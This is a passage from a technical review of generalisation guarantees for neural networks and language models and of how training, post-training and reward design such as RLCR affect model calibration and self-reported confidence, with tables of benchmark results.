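The bound also covers only fresh draws of each next token after the same preceding text, so it doesn't apply to new documents, and it doesn't measure whether the model's statements are true. It applies to a version of the model with compressed weights and slightly smoothed predictions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same limitation in an earlier bound for LLaMA2, which covers a version with 2-bit weights and not the original model. Another recent bound, in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), limits Gemma-2B's loss to 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 6.4.

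Bounds on later training can be much tighter. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that learns by attempting problems and receiving a reward for each correct answer. They first trained a strong version without limiting its size. They then trained a second version to imitate it while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The guarantee depends only on the final description, so the large intermediate model does not weaken it. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model.

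This required between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems with checkable answers. In the three domains with about half a million problems, the penalty for the size of the change was 7 to 8 points, which by their formula implies a description of very roughly 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. The compressed version kept 84% to 97% of the strong version's accuracy.

Safety judges, language models that decide whether another model's reply is harmful, can need far fewer labels. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted five such judges to four sets of labelled replies. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added ones. On the largest set, about 300,000 examples, LoRA's changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, and the error bounds were vacuous. Changing only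 a few numbers, with one shared scale for all of them, can shorten the description to 80 bits. With this approach, the bounds on that set fell to between 16.9% and 22.6%, but the measured error was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with LoRA.

The smallest set had only 792 examples. By their formula, an 80-bit change with a 5% training error on that set has a guaranteed error of at most about 19%. Eighty bits are too few to store 792 labels, but they also limit how much the judge can learn from those labels, so it must have most of its ability before the change.

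Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score and present this as a guarantee of calibration, but the guarantee is weak. The expected calibration error (ECE) can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, so a Brier score guaranteed to be at most 0.10 guarantees only that the ECE is at most 0.32. A judge's ECE may be much smaller without this bound being able to show it, because the Brier score includes both calibration error and the uncertainty that remains after perfect calibration.

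Error guarantees can also cover prompts, since a prompt is a short description of how to use a frozen model. But if the prior treats all tokens as equally likely, a prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 540 nats to describe. With 1,000 training examples, that adds 52 percentage points to the error bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reduces this penalty with priors that favour some prompts over others.

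All these bounds on adaptation treat the frozen model as part of the prior, so it must not have learned from the examples used in the bound. This is hard to check when the model's training data is undisclosed. The general-knowledge problems Zhu and colleagues used include MMLU, which has long been public. If the frozen model had memorised some of those answers, its training score would be too high, and no penalty in the bound would correct it. When the condition holds, the labels are new to almost all of the model, which is the same advantage held-out labels provide.

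### Measures that give no guarantee

Researchers have also looked for simpler measurements on a trained network that go up or down with its error on new inputs, even if they prove no limit. The main candidates are:

- *Margins*: how far the network's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the next best, over the training examples.
- *Norms*: the overall size of the weights, or how far they moved during training.
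- *Flatness*: how little the training loss rises when someone slightly changes the weights.

Some of these measures come from formal bounds on error, but those bounds can exceed 100 percent, in which case they guarantee nothing. Bazinet and colleagues computed a norm-based bound for their networks that was about 300 million percent on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR-10. Such a bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly.

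Jiang and colleagues tested this with more than 40 measures and over 10,000 trained networks. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) reports that no single measure was best across all the ways they varied the networks. Some norm-based measures were better for networks that generalised worse. Combining measures doesn't clearly solve the problem, since the scores in that comparison that combined flatness with norms had limited explanatory power, according to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026).

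Small changes in training can greatly alter these measures with little effect on the network's performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same image network under different settings on the same pictures of clothing. With one common training algorithm, the path norm, a measure of weight size summed along routes through the network, started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. Another algorithm gave values near 0.1 that didn't fall steadily. Lowering that algorithm's learning rate tenfold raised the norm above 100,000. The test error was similar throughout, so a developer comparing norms would have learned almost nothing about performance from the roughly millionfold difference.

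They found the opposite fault in a well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure. It was less sensitive to training settings, but gave almost the same values for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10. A measure based on the probability that randomly chosen weights would fit the labelled training set ranked the three datasets correctly. But it doesn't depend on how a particular network was trained, so it can't detect a training run that went wrong.

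Very different weights can produce identical outputs. In a simple two-layer network, multiplying all the weights of the first layer by 1,000 and dividing those of the second by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged, provided the units between them respond in proportion to positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in 2017 to show that flatness, as people then measured it, could differ greatly between networks that behave identically. Later definitions of flatness correct for the scale of the weights.

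### Reading quality from the weights alone

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a measure that uses neither training nor test data. Their software, WeightWatcher, takes each layer's weight matrix W and calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which show how strongly the layer amplifies inputs in different directions. It then fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues, in which the frequency of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A small α means a few directions dominate. Martin and Mahoney interpret this as a sign that the layer has learned correlations in its data, since layers with random weights normally lack this pattern.

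An exponent between 2 and 6 is supposed to indicate a well-trained layer, a lower one overfitting, and a higher one too little training. The limits vary, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) puts the upper one at 4, so a layer with an exponent of 5 would meet the first standard but not the second. According to *SETOL* (2025), which develops the theory further, such measures predict trends in the quality of vision and language models. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the software to look for over- and under-trained layers in a Polish language model. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) associates exponents below 2 with falling test accuracy late in training.

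Rescaling a layer doesn't change the exponent α, so the objection to norms doesn't apply to it. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) found another way to change the weights without changing the behaviour. They trained 100 small networks on MNIST to an average accuracy of 96.8%, and each layer's average exponent fell within the approved range. They then reset individual layers to their initial values or replaced them with new random values. Many networks kept their accuracy while the altered layer's exponent rose far above 6. Others lost much of their accuracy while the exponent stayed near 5. Some layers that had never been trained also had exponents in the approved range by chance.

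These experiments show that a good exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The exponent may still be useful for comparing networks that nobody has tampered with, because ordinary training doesn't replace a finished layer with a random one. The dispute is still open. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) defends the measure, but supporters of the measure need controlled evidence. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* points out that Martin and Mahoney's original correlations came from published models that differed in many ways, and finds that the exponent's predictive power depends on whether the networks differ in data quality or in training settings.

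Even with such evidence, the exponent could not measure accuracy by itself. The two-worlds argument applies here too, because the weights stay the same even if the correct answers change. Measuring accuracy from the weights alone therefore requires assuming that the network learned the right task from the training labels.

### A limit on one kind of explanation

Uniform convergence bounds limit the gap between training error and expected error for every model in some set at once. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter have argued that these bounds can't explain why large networks generalise. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) shows that in some settings with more parameters than examples, every such bound is vacuous, even though the trained model does well on new inputs.

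One of their examples is a linear classifier whose inputs contain a reliable signal and a very large number of random noise values. Training makes the classifier pick up both the signal and some of the noise in its training examples. The absorbed noise does no harm on new inputs, because their noise is unrelated to it. But reversing the sign of every noise value in the training set makes the classifier get every example wrong, because the absorbed noise now outweighs the signal. This altered set is just as likely to occur as the original, so a uniform bound has to allow for it and must permit a gap of nearly 100%. Restricting the bound to models that training is likely to produce doesn't help, since this classifier is one of them.

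The certificates for compressed or randomised predictors are still valid, and sometimes tight, but the argument suggests why researchers have had to modify networks to get them. Compression may remove the absorbed noise that makes the original network impossible to certify in this way. If so, the certificate doesn't explain why the original network did well.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee limits how often a predictor is actually wrong only if the training labels are correct. A certificate of 5.3% limits how often the predictor will disagree with the process that labelled the data. If that process repeats an outdated tax rule, the predictor can be wrong every time the rule matters and still satisfy its certificate.

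The examples must also be independent draws. Suppose the 30,000 examples in the calculation above are medical scans, ten near-copies from each of 3,000 patients. The sample then contains only about 3,000 independent cases, and using n = 3,000 raises the limit from 5.3% to 24.4%. The predictor, its training error and its divergence from the prior are the same in both calculations, so choosing the right n requires knowing how the scans were collected.

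Finally, future inputs and their correct answers must come from the same distribution as the training data. For a safety judge, Lamb and colleagues note that the same model must produce the replies, with the same settings and instructions, and the mix of user requests must stay the same. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues extend their guarantee to a new setting using labelled examples from it. If those examples were not used in training, the guarantee needs only the sampling margin and not the penalty for the model's description, as in an ordinary held-out test.

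## How training makes a model calibrated, and what undoes it

A bound on a model's error gives little information about its calibration. Yet training makes some models well calibrated even though nobody aimed for it, and later training often makes their calibration worse. Both outcomes depend largely on the score that training optimises.

### Why a proper scoring rule favours calibration

Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Its average log loss on those answers is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673 without changing any answers. If training continues until no improvement this simple is left, the model can't be overconfident in this way.

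*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its confidence values lowers its expected loss. The model doesn't have to be good, since a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day meets this condition if it rains on half of all days.

However, minimising a proper scoring rule isn't always enough to calibrate a model. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, states that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimises log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with one input, x. Half the examples are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, exactly half the examples are positive, but the best logistic regression curve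 rises from 19% at x = −1 to 81% at x = 1, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.12. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but logistic regression can fit only an S-shaped curve.

### The post-processing gap

Real training never removes every possible improvement, so Błasiok and colleagues also measure how much improvement is left. Write f for the model's confidence and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. An adjustment replaces f with f + η(f), where η changes no faster than f does and the result stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the most that any such adjustment can take off the Brier score:

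gap = E[(y − f)²] − min E[(y − f − η(f))²], over all allowed adjustments η.

They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error,

s = max E[(y − f) η(f)], over all η that change no faster than f and stay between −1 and 1.

It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model and never larger than the ECE. Unlike the ECE, it doesn't jump when the confidence values move slightly. The two quantities limit each other:

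s² ≤ gap ≤ 2s.

The proof starts by expanding the square, which shows that an adjustment η lowers the Brier score by 2E[(y − f)η(f)] − E[η(f)²]. The first term is at most 2s and the subtracted term is never negative, so the score can fall by at most 2s, which is the upper limit. For the lower limit, multiplying the η that attains s by s gives an adjustment that lowers the score by at least 2s² − s² = s².

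A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time has s = 0.1 and a gap of 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, which equals s². If the gap is at most 0.0025, then s is at most 0.05. A similar result holds for log loss if the adjustments are made to the logits.

A neural network is more likely than logistic regression to have a small gap, because one or two extra layers can compute any of these adjustments. If those layers helped noticeably, the developer would probably have added them. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for idealised training that exactly minimises the Brier score plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If every adjustment adds at most one unit, the gap can't exceed λ. They also suggest that ordinary training finds such adjustments without added layers, but call this conjecture "informal and speculative".

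### When the training data can reveal the gap

The theorem is about the loss on the whole population, and the gap measured on the training examples can be badly misleading. A classifier that has memorised its training labels predicts each of them correctly with nearly 100% confidence, so no adjustment helps and the gap is close to zero. If it is equally confident on new inputs but gets only 90% of them right, its ECE on those inputs is about 0.10.

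This probably explains why the image networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident. Their developers made many passes over fairly small data sets during training. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue training while the log loss on test images rises. Developers of language models instead watch the log loss and stop before it rises.

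Many large language models also see most of their training text only once, so the loss on a passage, recorded before the model learns from it, is as good as a held-out score. A developer could measure the gap from these records. The result would describe the model as it was when the losses were recorded, and repeated or copied passages would distort the measurement.

### Base models are calibrated over meanings

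A language model's log loss applies to tokens, so the argument so far predicts calibration only for the next token. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, and base models are usually well calibrated on these questions. Calibration on open-ended questions is less straightforward because many strings can express the same answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured confidence as the share of 50 replies that gave the most common answer. Their explanation of why this confidence should be calibrated extends the earlier example. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its most common answer has a 70% share. Making every phrasing of that answer less likely on those questions would lower the log loss.

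But the model writes one token at a time, so the change has to begin with the first token. Suppose half of a model's replies to "What is the capital of Australia?" begin with "Canberra" and half with "It's", and 40% of those that begin with "It's" go on to name Canberra. In total, 70% of the replies name Canberra. To reduce this to 60% while keeping the balance between phrasings, the chance of opening with "Canberra" has to fall from 50% to 43%, and the chance of naming Canberra after "It's" from 40% to 30%. Calculating these numbers requires knowing how likely each opening is to lead to an answer of Canberra.

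The full argument has three steps, with different degrees of support:

1. A model is calibrated over groups of answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this, including a version for approximate calibration.
2. Training a base model leaves no easily learned adjustment unused. This is an assumption, although a 2024 theorem supports a weaker claim.
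3. The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict, before and during its reply, which answer it will end up giving. The proof shows only that a small addition to the network could carry out the adjustment. Whether training would find it is a conjecture.

The condition in the third step concerns the model's own answer, which need not be correct.

The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, data set and style of reply, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), difficult facts (SimpleQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and mathematics mostly from competitions (OpenMathInstruct-2). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a phrase or a sentence. Small, inaccurate models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

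Base models were no longer calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. The argument predicts this, since a model usually can't tell what its answer will be before working through the problem. The models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the replies.

A more direct test used a small add-on to each base model, trained to predict the model's final answers from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of reply, poor predictions coincided with poor calibration. But these were only 15 cases, from one model family and one data set. Most of the cases where both were poor involved written-out reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning could be responsible.

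### How post-training undoes it

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated in the same experiments, and usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version further trained on example conversations, and a version then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The version trained on conversations, using log loss, stayed fairly well calibrated. Training on preferences, which doesn't use a proper scoring rule, made calibration much worse.

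Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a similar effect. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model's best guess on a certain type of question is right 60% of the time and its second guess 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives these two answers 60% and 40% of the time. But if each correct answer earns a reward of 1, that mixture earns 0.52 on average, while always giving the best guess earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, and confidence measured by agreement among its answers rises towards 100%, even though the best guess is still right only 60% of the time.

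Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this kind of change in Qwen3-8B. During training on mathematics, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its accuracy improved. They also claim to prove that a model with the maximum reward must put all its probability on a single response. This is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. The mistake doesn't matter for confidence measured by agreement, since all the correct responses give the same answer.

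Other parts of post-training may contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained for conversation are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. They also note that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

### Adding calibration to the reward

If the reward destroys calibration, a different reward might restore it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR, in which the model writes an answer and then a confidence q, and receives

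reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The second term is a Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This maximum rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability.

The penalty has to be bounded. The table shows the expected reward for an honest confidence under three rules:

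| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty only | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns as much as a certainly correct one. With log loss and a reward of 1 for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Raising the reward lowers this threshold but never removes it. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer is right and wrong. If the model states its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward never falls as p rises, provided that S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ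 for every p. For the Brier penalty the left side is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to vary how answerable the questions were. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.37 after training for correctness alone and 0.03 with RLCR, and accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other data sets, the base model had an ECE of 0.40, training for correctness alone raised it to 0.46, and RLCR lowered it to 0.21, an average error of 21 points, which they acknowledge is still large.

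The reward mattered more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the ordinary model reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 without the instruction.

### The successors of RLCR

The theorem behind RLCR describes the best possible policy, but training may not reach it. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy on competition mathematics compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Making correct replies more likely also raises an overconfident model's average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. However, they treat accuracy as fixed when calculating the calibration step. By their own formulas, a step that improves accuracy on a question raises accuracy at least as much as it raises average confidence, so the conflict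 isn't inevitable.

Their remedy is to reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. The target for the confidence combines the correctness of the reply with the success rate across all attempts at the question, which is less noisy. In their tests on five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and its accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

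Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. The paper also proves that if a model states one value with probability 1 − ε, training's total push to change this is at most proportional to ε. RLCR therefore reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not improve its discrimination. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

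Wang and colleagues first train the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. For a question that the model solves in 20 of 50 attempts, the target confidence is 0.7 for correct replies and 0.2 for wrong ones, so the average over all 50 is 0.4, which matches the model's success rate. Starting from this model improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. The targets are a compromise, though, because a model that reproduced them exactly would be right every time it said 0.7 on that question, instead of 70% of the time.

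Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid written numbers altogether. They reserve two tokens, take the relative probability of one over the other as the confidence, and train it directly against a similar target. They also provide a good test of how far earlier methods transfer, because they trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or programming and tested each version on both. These are the ECEs of its stated confidence:

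| Training reward | Mathematics, after training on mathematics | Mathematics, after training on code | Code, after training on code | Code, after training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.199 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.228 |
| Separate rewards (Ma and colleagues) | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.330 |

RLCR's calibration on code was three times worse after training on mathematics than after training on code, but its calibration on mathematics hardly depended on the training subject. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the training rewards. Fan and colleagues' method had an expected calibration error of 0.117 on mathematics after training on code, the best in that comparison.

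The newest of these methods, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right. After training on mathematics with this method, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 on six data sets from other fields and Qwen3-8B had 0.17, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for RLCR and about 0.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on mathematics was slightly higher, at 0.18. The mathematics tests included difficult competition problems, so test questions may not resemble the training questions even when they share a subject.

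### Can a model predict its own loss?

A calibrated model could still have more information about its errors than its confidence conveys. Some developers therefore give a network a second output that estimates the network's loss on each input. *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) works out when such an estimate is useful for yes-or-no predictions.

A forecast already implies an estimate of its own loss. If a model forecasts p and takes this at face value, it should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%. The actual score differs from this estimate by

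(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

Predicting the difference therefore means predicting y − p, the error in the forecast. Anyone who can do that can also correct the forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts 70% for every patient, and the outcome is positive for 90% of the younger half and 50% of the older half. Overall the model is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.21, as expected. But the score is 0.13 for younger patients and 0.29 for older ones. A loss predictor that sees the patient's age can learn this difference and do better than the constant 0.21. It has then found that the model is miscalibrated within each age group, and it would be better to use this finding to change the forecasts to 90% and 50%.

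Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They measure a loss predictor's advantage by how much it reduces the mean squared error of the estimated loss compared with p(1 − p). Let A be the largest advantage of any loss predictor of a given type, and let M be the largest calibration error on the subgroups that these predictors can pick out, with each error weighted by 1 − 2p. Then M is at least A/2, and some predictor in a slightly larger class has an advantage of at least M². A useful loss predictor therefore exists only when the model is miscalibrated on some recognisable subgroup.

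The weighting creates a blind spot at p = ½, where the Brier score is 0.25 whatever the outcome. A model that always forecasts 50% can therefore predict its loss perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Other scoring rules can have blind spots at other probabilities, so using several avoids this problem.

In experiments on credit default and bank marketing data, loss predictors gained more when the calibration error in the worst subgroup was larger. They gained almost nothing on models that were well calibrated from the start, such as random forests. A second output that estimates the loss can still help during training by exposing faults in the main output. If it remains useful at the end of training, the main output can still be improved.

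A loss predictor with information the model lacks can estimate the model's loss better than the model can, even if the model is well calibrated on every subgroup visible in its own inputs. For example, a hospital may have doctors' notes that the developer of an X-ray model never saw, and a loss predictor could use them. Like every loss predictor here, it must first learn from labelled cases.

### Calibration comes from the training labels

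In a base model's training text, each token is the label for the text before it. In RLCR, the labels come from reference answers. In both cases, calibration comes from training on these labels, and the argument that the model is calibrated covers only the distribution the labels came from.

Without using any correct answers, Nakkiran and colleagues can forecast whether a base model will be calibrated. They test whether the model can predict its own answers, which takes only questions and the model's replies. The two-worlds argument still applies, because the test gives the same result whether or not the answers are right. The test is therefore informative only if the questions resemble the training text and the facts have stayed the same.

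Nakkiran and colleagues state the first of these conditions explicitly. Strictly, their theory applies only to a model trained on the same distribution as the test questions, but they assume that varied training text is close enough. They expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Calibration on a varied collection of text doesn't guarantee calibration on each part of it either, as the example of the younger and older patients shows. To be calibrated on trivia and mathematics separately, a base model must also be able to tell them apart, which is easy. But a model can't correct separately for cases that look identical, such as questions about a tax rule before and after an amendment that the questions don't mention.

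## Language models judging their own answers and chances of success

Different ways of measuring a trained language model's confidence in the same answer can give different results. Five methods are common. None needs correct answers when it is used, but developers often use correct answers earlier, when setting up the method or training the model.

| Method | What the confidence is | Where correct answers can enter |
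|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of the answer's tokens given the question, usually averaged over the tokens | The training text |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the model reads the question with a proposed answer and judges it | Worked examples in the prompt |
| P(IK), for "I know" | The output of an added layer that reads only the question | Records of which questions the model got right, used to train the layer |
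| Stated percentage | A number that the model writes | Post-training, or tests to choose the wording of the request |
| Agreement | The share of repeated replies that match the answer | The training text |

Token probability measures how likely the model was to write particular words, so it may understate the model's confidence in an answer that can be phrased in several ways. Lettered multiple-choice options avoid this problem, as does P(True), which turns any answer into a true-or-false question. P(IK) is available before the model answers, so it can help someone decide whether to use the model for that question.

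### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK) and tested them on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, as base models usually are. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both their accuracy and calibration.

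P(True) distinguished many of the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. It worked better when the prompt showed the model several of its own alternative answers. However, P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples, which came from the same test. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on discrimination. This suggests that the models could already rank their answers fairly well but needed labelled examples to put their confidence on the right scale.

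To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers to many questions and recorded which were correct. A layer trained only on trivia also tended to give higher scores to the arithmetic, story-completion and programming tasks that the model could solve, but those scores were poorly calibrated. A score of 60% might mean a 60% chance of success on trivia but a 30% chance on programming, and finding this out would require labelled programming tasks. The scores also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint, so they reflected more than the question's topic.

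### Confidence in more recent models

In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues compared three of these methods on 99 trivia questions (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*). They had no access to token probabilities, so their version of P(True) was a number the model wrote in a second conversation about its answer.

| Confidence | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE |
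|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more replies | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 made eight, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Still, the stated confidence was clearly informative and required no extra replies.

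The wording of the request also affected the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two other ways. One was to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtract it from 100%. The confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of 80%. A system that automatically accepted answers above that threshold would have accepted those answers under one wording but not another.

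Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested P(True) and several variants on five models. They report that calibration stays about the same as models get smaller, even though accuracy falls. But they measured AUROC, which shows how well confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, not how well calibrated the scores are. The AUROC values were also modest. On MMLU, the best method reached 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.72 for Ministral-3-3B, a much smaller and less accurate model. The smaller model isn't necessarily better at judging answers, because each model judged its own, and the mistakes a strong model still makes may be harder to recognise.

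Independent testers have published some calibration figures for stronger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports the Brier scores of 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, where lower scores are better. Some questions required careful calculation, while others were nearly impossible to answer without looking something up, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, which would score 0.1875 on average. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

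These Brier scores reflect accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so assigning 82.7% confidence to every answer would have given it a score of 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The two leading scores were equal to three decimal places, which makes them weak evidence for ffrench-Constant and colleagues' conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

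*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured models' calibration when filling gaps in proofs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models differed more at the highest confidence level, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was under 1 point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1. This level matters most to someone deciding which answers to accept without checking.

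*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was clearly overconfident. The model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In the audit's easier condition, 123 answers fell in this range. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% were correct. The sampling error, about 7 points, is too small to explain the gap. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Comparable figures for the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, don't seem to exist yet.

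### Learning confidence from pairs of replies

Measuring agreement normally takes many replies to each question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes a method called BASC that needs fewer. The developer has the model answer each of a few hundred unlabelled questions twice and records only whether the two answers match.

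Whether two answers match is weak evidence about a single question, so BASC pools the results from many questions. Suppose 100 first answers have a token probability of about 95%, and the second answer matches the first in 70 cases. BASC then estimates the average agreement at that token probability as 70%, and gives later answers with a similar token probability a confidence of 70%. It uses isotonic regression to fit these corrections across all token probabilities. After that, the user needs only one reply per question. A more elaborate version replaces the token probabilities with the output of a small predictor of agreement, trained on the model's internal activity.

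Zollo and colleagues tested BASC on nine open reasoning models and five sets of mathematical and factual questions. Not every model answered every set, so there were 36 combinations of model and question set. The researchers also ran tests in which the unlabelled questions came from a different language or question set. The last column gives the results of those tests. Its values can be compared with one another but not with those in the first ECE column, because the tests covered a different mix of combinations.

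| Confidence | ECE, same kind of questions | AUROC, same kind of questions | ECE, different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 | 0.175 |
| Stated percentage | 0.268 | 0.635 | 0.236 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.069 | 0.647 | 0.134 |
| BASC with a trained predictor | 0.083 | 0.685 | 0.110 |
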